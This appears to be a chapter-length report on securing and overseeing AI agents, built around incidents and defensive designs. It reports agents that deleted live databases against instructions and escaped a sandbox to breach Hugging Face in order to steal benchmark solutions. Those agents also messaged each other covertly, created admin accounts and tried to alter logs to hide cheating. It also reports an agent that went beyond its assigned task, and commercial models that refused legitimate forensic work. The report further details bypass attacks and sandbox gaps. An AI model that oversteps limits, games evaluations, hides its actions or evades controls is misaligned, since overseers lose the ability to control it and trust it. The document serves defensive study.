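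Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

Crane blames Cursor for safeguards that didn't work and Railway for how it built its service. Railway's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) focuses more on the token PocketOS used, which covered its entire account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to pick.

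Crane overstates the problem when he says that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. A token for the staging environment alone should have prevented the deletion. But he has a point about types of action, since none of the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists was limited to, say, managing domain names. In a later forum thread, sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user was still asking for keys with a limited scope.

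Railway accepts more of the blame for how deletion worked. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to API deletions. It also keeps emergency backups at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's control panel, which helps explain why Crane believed the data was lost. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, and both companies confirmed the recovery to Leib (2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

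Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's official connector, which has a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". The connector can limit only requests that go through it. The PocketOS agent had a command line and a valid token, so it could have bypassed the connector and sent the same request.

### Kiro: the agent or the access settings

In December 2025, a tool that shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, their spending had a 13-hour outage. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

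Amazon blames "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It adds that the outage affected one service in one region and that no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

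The two accounts are compatible. The role made the deletion possible, and Kiro's decision, if the Financial Times is right, explains why it was attempted. A conventional script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step into it, so a role that is too broad may do no harm for years, whereas an agent may use the extra permissions on its first day. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. An agent in that position has all of the engineer's access, like an invoice agent that uses the clerk's login.

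It is harder to judge whether agents cause more outages at Amazon. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. But a role with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion reported in the December outage, whichever account of that outage is correct.

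### Which safeguards would have helped

Four design choices come up in these cases. The table shows how each would probably have changed the outcome.

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate development and live systems | Live records survive | No change, because the token worked in both | No outage, if the agent works only on the test system |
| A credential that cannot delete | Live records survive | Live database survives | The reported deletion fails |
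| No delete action among the agent's tools | Helps only if the agent can't write its own database commands | No change, because the agent used the command line | Depends on Kiro's other tools |
| Backups that the agent's credential cannot reach | Records still disappear, but recovery is certain | Hours or days of bookings missing, not three months | Shortens the outage only if lost data prolonged it |

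Separating the systems is the best starting point because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. But the separation has to include credentials, and PocketOS had a token that wasn't restricted by it. Another drawback is that software that works on a few invented records may fail on real ones. Replit's read-only copy solves that problem but gives the agent access to customers' data, which then needs its own data boundary.

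A credential that does not allow deletion should not allow overwriting either, because an agent with permission to update customer records could blank all of them without deleting any. For many tasks on a live system, permission to read, or to read and add new records, is enough.

Clinton recommends removing the delete action from an agent's tools if a company most fears losing its production database. This works well for an office agent with a fixed list of tools. He warns that it works less well for agents that control an engineer's browser or command line, because they can delete things through either one.

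Backups limit the damage from a deletion. They should belong to a different account, so that no credential the agent might find can delete them. Somebody should also practise restoring them, or the company may not discover that they are incomplete until it needs them. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). A restore can also destroy good data. If Replit's customers restore a database to noon, they lose every order that arrived after noon.

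### Approving one exact action

Some agents need to change live systems, for example to repair a fault or remove unused storage. The company can let such an agent propose changes while a separate program holds the authority to make them. Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. Because of approval fatigue, it makes sense to reserve these confirmations for changes that nobody can undo.

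The approval also has to cover the action that runs. If a manager approves deleting a staging volume and the agent then sends the live volume's identifier, the approval doesn't protect the live volume.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested a system that enforces this. It divides the work among four roles:

1. A planner, the agent's part, drafts an action.
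2. A policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person. The gate is ordinary code with 17 rules, and the agent can't modify it. If nobody answers, the gate denies the action.
3. An executor, which has the necessary privileges, checks the approval again and runs the action.
4. An auditor reviews the records on a schedule.

Each approval contains a digital fingerprint of the exact file that will run, and it works only once. Jing added both features after tests showed they were needed. The first version checked only the description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace it with another and run that. In two of seven such tests, the replacement deleted a decoy file. Checking the fingerprint just before execution raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. An earlier version also let agents reuse some old approvals, which Jing prevented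 by making each approval single-use.

The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 117 working "bypass" attacks. In a bypass attack, the agent disguises a forbidden command, for instance by writing a file's location in an unusual way.

| Configuration | Bypass attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% |
| Simple rules on the command's text | 43.6% | 100% |
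| Full system without a sandbox | 30.8% | 100% |
| Full system with a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came entirely from an operating-system sandbox, so the division of roles explains only part of the improvement. The sandbox also caused all the failures on ordinary tasks. For example, the gate allowed work in a temporary folder where the sandbox blocked writing. The full system still has a "false allow" rate of 23.0%, apparently 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations in the benchmark.

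The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, 5 of 66 (7.6%) succeeded, but not the five the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the agent's workspace without any error message. The sandbox blocked writes outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletions only on the drive that held the workspace. A company that tests its sandbox only by trying to write a forbidden file would miss this gap. With the sandbox off, two of the attacks reached the live installation over a network share and deleted a protected file, which Jing restored.

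For comparison, Jing gave three models a written instruction to require approval before anything dangerous, then asked each to judge 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations and 94.7% of bypass attempts. In these figures, Jing counts a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent might approve its own request. By this count GPT-6 Astra permitted everything, though it asked for approval in about a third of its answers. If an attentive person had answered the requests, the models would have done better, and so would Jing's system, which was scored by the same rule.

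The variation between runs doesn't depend on that assumption. Jing set the models' randomness to its minimum, yet all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A company that tests once whether its agent asks before deleting something may therefore get a different result the next time. Jing's gate always gives the same result for the same action, whichever model proposed it. The experiment covers only one Windows computer, and Jing, working alone, designed both the system and the attacks.

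### Credentials created for a single action

Jing's executor always holds its privileges. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a broker that creates a credential only when an approved action is about to run. The agent never holds a credential that can change the live system. The broker's credential is short-lived and narrow, like the invoice agent's task tokens, but it permits only one exact change.

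Suppose an agent wants to delete an unused test volume. It submits a proposal that names the operation, the volume and any settings. A separate service checks the proposal against the company's rules and signs a certificate. When the agent asks to go ahead, the broker checks eight conditions, all of which must hold:

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Signature | The approving service signed the certificate |
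| Match | The request names the same operation, volume and settings |
| Time | The certificate has not expired |
| Policy | The company's rules are the same as at approval |
| Revocation | Nobody has cancelled outstanding approvals |
| Drift | The volume has not changed in a way that matters, for example because a live service now uses it |
| Replay | Nobody has used the certificate before |
| Scope | The system can enforce every limit in the certificate |

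The broker then creates the credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the credential lasts 60 seconds. On AWS it lasts 15 minutes, the shortest Amazon allows, but it works only for the approved type of action on the approved resource.

He and Yu sent their prototype 1,000 invalid requests of each of nine kinds, and it rejected all of them. This shows that the checks work as written, but it doesn't show that an inventive attacker would fail. The broker typically added 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes and 137 on AWS, though the paper's conclusion gives 195 for AWS. These delays are trivial for an action like deleting a database. Strict drift checks are more of a nuisance, because even editing a label on the resource can invalidate an approval. They rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload.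 If the broker fails, agents can't change anything until it recovers, so people need a separate way to make changes in an emergency.

The broker doesn't check whether a change is wise, so it will delete the wrong database if the approving service signs a certificate to do so. He and Yu prove that an agent can't get around the broker, but the proof assumes that the live system rejects every credential from elsewhere. At PocketOS, that assumption would have been false as long as the old domain token still worked. A company that installs such a broker therefore has to find and cancel its existing tokens, including any left forgotten in files.

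## The Hugging Face intrusion: detecting, containing and recovering from compromise

An agent may find a forgotten token before the company does, so the company also needs a plan for an agent that is already misusing its access. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI agents left their intended environment and entered part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed accounts that show how long each step of the response took and what delayed it.

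The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack vulnerable software. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat. They guessed that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and set out to copy them.

### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives this sequence:

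| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have administrator access to an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
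| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again, and the companies realise that they are probably investigating the same incident |

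The alert on 27 June concerned a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were misusing an internal package service, which supplies software libraries. They were leaving messages there and using it to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. A network scan may have looked normal for agents whose job was to attack software. If so, staff will have the same difficulty with any agent that has a broad task, because misbehaviour can look like part of the task.

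On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. The responders who investigated the next day did much of what a good plan requires. They took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the developer. But they treated the problem as a break-in at one service. The people leading the response didn't know about the agents' messages or see their significance, although other staff had noticed them in May and again in June. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the service.

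The agents gained administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers) less than 13 hours after they could first run commands on one Hugging Face server. OpenAI's next alert came eight days after the intrusion began and concerned its own network. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI discovered its own responsibility.

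OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". The summary's wording is fairer, because two weeks before the intrusion the on-call staff had already identified the run and the service it was misusing.

### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the attack

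Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security data, and this system detected the intrusion by connecting several weak signals, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But the alert was not labelled critical, and nobody paged the on-call team immediately. This mistake delayed the response, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*.

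Staff then shut down the dataset service the agents had entered through and cut off their internal access. This was difficult because the agents tried another route whenever one closed. They had also registered devices on Hugging Face's private network 181 times, and some of their programs could return after being deleted. Removing the devices and programs one at a time would have achieved little while the agents still had the credentials to add more, so Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and rebuilt the compromised machines.

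Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most attempts failed. Hugging Face, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, explains that thousands of failures hid the successful path and that rebuilding the sequence by hand was impractical. The investigators used language models to reconstruct the timeline, decode hidden data and list the credentials the agents had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days. An ordinary text search found only a fraction of the exposed credentials, because the agents had encoded most of them.

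The first models Hugging Face tried, from commercial providers, refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running it on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams, but SANS, a security training organisation, advises companies to have an already tested model ready rather than rely on getting such an exception during an emergency.

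The reconstruction also depended on the agents' own logs, which another victim may not be able to get. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs from an outside machine that the agents were using as a base, and matched them with records from its servers and API. Without the agents' logs, Hugging Face would have found it much harder to tell what the agents were trying to do.

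The intrusion reached far but did limited damage. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to contain benchmark challenges and solutions. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the company found no unauthorised change to the software its customers use.

### What made the response harder

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package service. Responders can't revoke a shared credential for one agent without cutting off the others, which makes them reluctant to act on weak evidence. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads only after the July outage. Similarly, one of Hugging Face's internal services used a single powerful credential for several clusters. The agents stole it and gained administrative authority in multiple clusters almost at once. Separate credentials would have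 limited what the agents gained and let responders cut off one cluster at a time.

OpenAI also relied on one permitted service as part of its boundary. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach the package service, which was connected to the internet. Like the approved domain in the Cowork leak, the service could be used for more than its designers intended. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this bad design because supposedly isolated agents shared a component with network access. He argues that modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, have further barriers because their designers assume an attacker will eventually get through.

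OpenAI in effect replies that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. That shows how capable the models are, but it also supports Horatau's argument. Nobody can patch an unknown flaw, so the design has to limit the damage when someone finds one. Many companies run package services of this kind and let coding agents use them, so they should check what an agent could reach if it took over the service.

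Some of the credentials the agents used belonged to strangers. The agents found 14 credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset, where the owners had presumably exposed them by mistake. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. OpenAI could stop its agents, but it depended on the owners of those services to cancel the credentials. A response plan therefore needs contact details for the companies whose services an agent can reach. Those companies also need to search public sites for their customers' exposed credentials, because an agent may find them first.

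### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first removed what the agents had left behind and withdrew the package service from the research environment. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down every workload using the main research model's family, but on 29 July it shut down another version it had missed. A company can't be sure it has stopped an agent unless it has a complete list of where that agent runs.

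OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. It also bars this code from reaching the internet indirectly, though some workloads may use a restricted cache of web content. OpenAI is building tools that can stop every run of a given type at once.

Before the incident, OpenAI used models to check other models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run these monitors on the July tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive.

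According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A page alone might not have been enough, since the staff who received the June alert let the run continue. The new default of pausing the run could have changed that decision, but only if the alert had been rated severe. Hugging Face's delay shows that a system can rank a serious alert too low.

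Fake credentials can produce alerts that are easier to classify. A company can leave them where no legitimate task would use them, so any attempt to log in with one is a strong sign of trouble. SANS recommends using these decoys widely because agents can't easily distinguish them from real credentials. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

Containment required both revoking the agents' access and stopping the agents, and each company at first did only one. Hugging Face revoked access on 13 July but could not stop the agents, which were running at OpenAI. OpenAI's tests continued for another six days, and agents in those tests gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own clusters. When OpenAI began stopping the runs, this did not cancel the credentials the agents had copied elsewhere or remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created,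 which responders had to delete separately.

It is safer to pause the agent or cut its network connection before revoking its credentials, as long as this takes seconds. If responders revoke a credential while the agent is still running, the agent receives an error and may look for another way to finish its task. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token after a credential problem, and the agents at Hugging Face kept changing routes. If the agent may already have sent a credential to someone else, responders should revoke that credential at the same time as they stop the agent, without waiting for it to expire.

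OpenAI's enterprise guide divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For the insurance company's support agent, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the company does | What happened in the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pauses the agent, its scheduled runs and any work it has passed to other agents | OpenAI's tests ran for six days after Hugging Face cut off access |
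| Contain | Revokes the agent's tokens and disables the affected connector, then tests that neither works | Copies of Hugging Face credentials remained in an outside account |
| Recover | Removes accounts and files the agent created, checks its memory, and restores damaged records from backups | Agents regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind |
| Learn | Changes the rule, alert or permission that failed | OpenAI fixed a known flaw on 5 July, but agents reached the internet again within days |

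The containment test matters because Cline once revoked the wrong token and believed it was safe. Responders should also save a copy of the sandbox before destroying it, or they may lose the evidence that shows what to revoke.

Recovery can require changes to the agent itself. OpenAI had trained its research model during the weeks when agents were exchanging messages through the package service. Wiping the service deleted the messages but not what the model had learned, and agents soon found a new way to communicate. Few companies train their own models, but many agents keep a memory between tasks, and a new sandbox won't remove an instruction that an attacker has planted in that memory.

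### What the logs must record

After the insurance agent sends a suspicious request, responders need more than one log to find out who assigned the task, which agent acted, what it tried to do, whether a control stopped it, and what changed.

| Log | What it should record | What responders can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user, the agent, the task, tool calls and approvals | Why the agent acted and who had authorised the work |
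| Access gateway | The credential's identifier, the requested action, its destination and whether the gateway allowed it | What the agent attempted, and under whose authority |
| Sandbox or computer | Programs, file access and network connections | What the agent's code did after a tool call started it |
| Affected system | The record or setting, and its state before and after | What damage the agent completed |

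The four logs should include the same task identifier so that responders can join them. Without it, responders would have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several agents act at once. If the agents also share a credential, responders won't be able to tell them apart in the gateway log.

OpenAI's guide sensibly advises companies to minimise sensitive content in logs, since prompts and records may contain private data. But Hugging Face needed the actual commands to find out which credentials the agents had taken, and a log that recorded only "ran a script" would have been little help. The company could keep the full commands for a limited time in a separate store that only investigators can open, and keep the less sensitive details for longer.

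The agent must not be able to alter these records. In OpenAI's tests, agents sometimes tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders. OpenAI found no case where this affected the logs its graders and monitors used. But on 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for the tool that monitors its network. A company should keep the credentials that control its logs and alerts in a system its agents cannot reach.

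### Who may stop a run

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the alert had paged someone at once and the 30-minute rule had applied, the run would have paused by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

The person on call should be able to pause an agent without first persuading its owner. Even weak evidence can justify a pause if the pause costs little. Suppose an unnecessary pause would cost a company $5,000 in lost work, while letting a real intrusion continue would cost $1 million. Pausing is then cheaper on average if the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.5%. On 27 June, the staff had much stronger evidence than this threshold requires, because they had already found agents misusing an internal service.

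Pausing an agent can do harm. If it is halfway through converting a live database, stopping could leave the records in a worse state than finishing or undoing the work would. The company therefore has to decide in advance where each agent can safely stop. The support agent can stop at almost any point, but an agent that makes payments should finish or cancel the current payment first.

OpenAI gives somewhat different advice about automatic stops to its customers and its own staff. The enterprise guide limits automated response to containment steps the customer has approved in advance, and leaves serious or ambiguous incidents to people. For its own research, OpenAI eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown when problems are severe. The two approaches are compatible if a company approves the automatic pause beforehand and leaves later decisions, such as whether to delete the environment,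 to people.

Restarting an agent should require more authority than stopping it. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the known route and resumed its tests, although nobody in charge had understood the agents' wider behaviour. The person who approves a restart should see evidence that the cause is known and that the new controls work against it. Otherwise the company may run the same agent on the same task with only one flaw fixed. OpenAI is now writing down who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

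### What to rehearse

OpenAI's guide recommends that companies run drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one in which the agent tries to send out sensitive data. The July incident suggests several other drills.

| Exercise | What the company should be able to do |
|---|---|
| On a Sunday, a support agent starts opening unrelated cases | The person on call pauses it within 30 minutes without a manager's permission |
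| An attacker copies a connector's credential | Responders revoke it and every token issued from it, then confirm that a test request fails |
| An agent tries to send customer records outside | Responders establish which records left, if any, and who received them |
| An agent has used another company's account | Responders reach that company's security team the same day |
| A commercial model refuses to analyse the logs | A model on the company's own servers reconstructs what happened |

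The Sunday drill is realistic because OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a weekend, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

A drill should also include ambiguous evidence. If it starts with an announcement that an agent has been hijacked, staff will know to stop the agent. They are more likely to repeat the June mistake if they see only a network scan from an agent that is supposed to scan networks. The company should time every step, because an agent acting at the average rate in the July incident could take about 80 actions during half an hour of indecision.

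### How far the test applies to ordinary deployments

OpenAI had removed several safeguards to measure what its models could do. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous security work, the usual instructions to stay within bounds, or Codex's automatic reviewer. The research model that did most of the damage was a prototype trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but with reduced safeguards.

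The tasks were unusual too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Agents that could spend longer reasoning were also more likely to join in. An office agent rarely spends days on a problem that may have no solution, so we can't infer from the incident how often one would behave this way.

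In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the underlying rates. If the original rate were one run in 100, a 100-fold reduction would still leave one in 10,000. A company can't use the ratio to predict its own risk without knowing how its tasks compare with ExploitGym.

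Some of the earlier trouble arose in more ordinary work. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to compromise the package service to reach them, and failed. This agent was also in a research environment, but an office worker could have been given the same task. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Companies can help by giving agents a simple way to report that they can't finish, and by not treating every unfinished task as a failure.

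Hugging Face's experience applies more directly to ordinary companies, because its systems were in normal use and its staff did not know they were facing a test. According to SANS, Joshua Wright, a member of its panel on the incident, thought nothing in the attack was new. The individual flaws may have been unknown, but excessive permissions and reusable credentials are familiar problems. Attackers who run their own models can also leave the safeguards off. OpenAI's production controls may make its customers' agents much safer, but they won't protect those customers from other people's agents.

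## Anthropic's incident-response agent: which team decides what

A company can decide in advance who may stop an agent, but someone must first approve the agent to run. At Anthropic, each proposed agent goes through a security review. Clinton described the review in July 2026 and worked through it for an agent the company had started building more than a year earlier.

The agent helps with security incidents. An engineer who gets paged normally has to open a Slack channel, bring in the right people and write everything down while looking for the cause. The agent takes over much of this work with three tools, which let it read Anthropic's production logs, open and run the incident channel in Slack, and draft the report that follows. Clinton says the logs contain no personal information.

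### Four questions

The reviewers ask what untrusted content the agent takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how large its blast radius would be if it were misaligned, and how well staff can observe it. Untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or a public code repository. Clinton estimates blast radius by multiplying scope by severity. Neither has a unit, so the result is only a rough ranking, with a nuisance affecting one file far below a company-wide data leak. Observability depends on whether staff can tell the agent's actions from a person's, and whether the records reach the system the security team already uses to investigate incidents.

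| Question | Answer at the first review | After the model upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None, only Anthropic's own logs and Slack | The same sources |
| Actions, and on whose behalf | Reads, Slack messages and new documents, under a service account; no edits, deletions, permission changes or outside addresses | The same tools, but a Slack message could now lead another agent to write code |
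| Blast radius | Mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted incident channel | A log line in a proposed code change |
| Observability | Every action goes to the security team's monitoring system | The same, and the request to the other agent was visible in Slack |

The answer "none" to the question about untrusted content is doubtful. Production logs often record text that outsiders supplied, such as the web address a visitor requested or a name typed into a form. In Ubl and Arora's example, the theft of a credential began with an attacker's message in a log file. By Clinton's definition, logs are untrusted unless somebody removes such text before the agent reads them. Slack isn't entirely safe either, since Anthropic's researchers once shared a working attack prompt in a thread that the company's agents could read.

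This matters because Clinton advises companies to move quickly when an agent reads nothing untrusted. The mistake would probably do little harm here, because the other answers limit the damage. But an agent with wider permissions could get a quick approval on the same false assumption.

### The upgrade of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or instructions. Soon afterwards, during an incident, the agent noticed that it had already found the root cause in a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to an error. It had finished its task, and the on-call engineer had not yet arrived.

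The agent couldn't change code, so it used Slack to ask another internal agent that could. The second agent wrote a fix and submitted it as a pull request, which a person reviewed before it went into production.

Staff later read the first agent's reasoning. It had noted that it had done what it was asked, and it had considered fixing the problem because no human was there. Clinton had expected the monitoring to reveal anything unexpected within minutes, but he doesn't say how soon anyone noticed this.

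Several limits stayed in place. The agent gained no new credentials, the second agent could only propose a change, and a person had to approve it. The request was also visible in the Slack channel. But the reviewers had misjudged what the agent could do, because they counted Slack messages as harmless output. A message can have much larger effects when another agent acts on it. An invoice agent could get a subscription renewed through a procurement agent in the same way. Reviewers therefore need to ask, for every place an agent can write, who or what reads it and what that reader can do.

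Clinton concludes that a company should limit what an agent can access and do instead of relying on what it believes today's model can't do. The incident supports him, but the most important limit was on the second agent, which couldn't deploy its own fixes. Otherwise, the same Slack message would have changed the live system with nobody present.

His estimate of the new worst case, a log line in a proposed code change, also assumes that the reviewer would catch a bad fix, but a reviewer has good reason to hurry while a service is down. Anthropic has since made these requests between agents a regular part of its incident response, with people watching the work instead of approving each step. By July 2026, more than half of the code in its pull requests came from agents like the second one, so much depends on how carefully people review it.

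### Why a new model needs a new review

A company that reviews its agents only when their permissions change would have missed this upgrade. OpenAI advises customers to reassess an agent when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments, but doesn't list a new model. The agent's autonomy arguably increased in November, though nobody had granted it more, and the increase became visible only when the agent used it.

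An obvious objection to these reviews is their cost, since developers release new models every few months and a large company may have hundreds of agents. Most of the reviews will also find nothing if the limits on each agent are properly enforced.

A short check would answer much of this objection. The company could replay a few past tasks with the new model in a test environment that includes test copies of the agents it can contact, then compare its actions with the old model's. It would repeat the full review only if the new model took a different kind of action. A few replays can easily miss rare behaviour, so the company would still need enforced limits.

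Clinton recommends designing controls for the model a company expects to have in six months. He also warns against relying on elaborate instructions as a safeguard, because developers remove them once smarter models can do the task without them. This may happen without anyone in security knowing that the instructions were a safeguard.

### Dividing the decisions inside a company

Somebody has to notice the new model and start the review. Clinton uses "we" for the people who built the incident-response agent and the people who assessed it, which suggests that Anthropic's security department did both. That is reasonable for an agent that serves the security department, but most agents serve other groups.

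At the insurance company, the head of customer support would be the support agent's business owner, who wants the agent and answers for its results. An engineering team would build the agent, a platform team would run the sandboxes, network rules and credential broker, and the security team would assess the risk. The decisions might then fall as follows:

| Decision | Who proposes | Who builds | Who approves | Who can stop the agent |
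|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Engineering | Platform | Security | Platform, by ending the task or closing the sandbox |
| Credentials | Engineering | Platform | Security and the owner of the system they open | Security, by revoking them |
| Data | Business owner | Platform | The administrator of the connectors and the data's owner | The administrator, by switching connectors off |
| Response | Security | Security and platform | An executive with authority to accept the remaining risk | The person on call |

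Only some of these entries come from sources. OpenAI says that the teams managing agents should be able to stop a single task or runtime, and that security teams should be able to stop unsafe work and revoke the authority behind it. Clinton supplies the administrator's two roles and the principle that only people with the authority to accept a risk may accept it. The on-call entry follows from the delays in OpenAI's response to the July intrusion. The rest, including everything under "who proposes" and "who builds", is inferred from how companies commonly divide such work. At a small company, one person may hold several of these roles.

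The responses in the last column have to work quickly. Clinton compares an agent that drifts from its purpose to an employee who misuses legitimate access. He cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain such insider incidents. At the Hugging Face intrusion's average rate of one action every 22 seconds, an agent could take about 263,000 actions in that time.

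Suppose the head of support wants the agent to search the web to check repair prices, and the security team refuses because a search could leak customer records. A delay does little harm to the security team, and a leak may do little harm to the support department, so each has a reason to judge the risk in its own favour. An executive responsible for both can choose a compromise, such as a search tool that accepts only the name of a car part, or accept the risk in writing.

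Clinton wants these decisions to go into a live risk register, a list of known risks that feeds an executive risk council. He argues that quarterly reviews of the register are too slow to govern systems that change faster than people can document new risks. His company's agents now help assess risks, but people still decide whether to accept those risks.

### Dividing them between customer and provider

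An outside company usually makes some of the decisions too. OpenAI distinguishes between agents that an enterprise runs on infrastructure it controls and agents that run on a provider's platform:

| Responsibility | Enterprise runs the agent | Provider's platform runs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Provider | Provider |
| Runtime and infrastructure | Enterprise | Mostly the provider |
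| Credentials | Enterprise | The provider protects those it stores; the enterprise limits and checks the access it grants |
| Users, data, authority and approvals | Enterprise | Enterprise |

The last row is the same in both arrangements, so a company that rents an agent still needs a business owner for it. The company can also inspect less of a rented agent. OpenAI advises security teams to learn which controls they can observe directly and what evidence the provider can supply about the others. Clinton suggests asking vendors which controls they can demonstrate in the customer's own systems today, which is a better test than a list of features.

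OpenAI's division of responsibilities doesn't settle who must act when the model changes. A customer that wants to repeat its review needs notice of the change and, ideally, the right to keep the old model until the review is finished. It should ask for both in the contract. Otherwise, the provider could improve the model overnight and change what the agent does with permissions the customer approved months earlier.

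### Official and expert guidance

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance (CISA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) addresses developers, vendors and operators, and marks which parts matter most to each. Developers should build in human control points and give every agent a separate identity. Operators should state in their policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. Operators or the system's designers must decide when an action needs human approval, and the agent must never decide this itself. In November 2025, Anthropic's agent chose to seek a fix, but it did not decide whether a person would review that fix.

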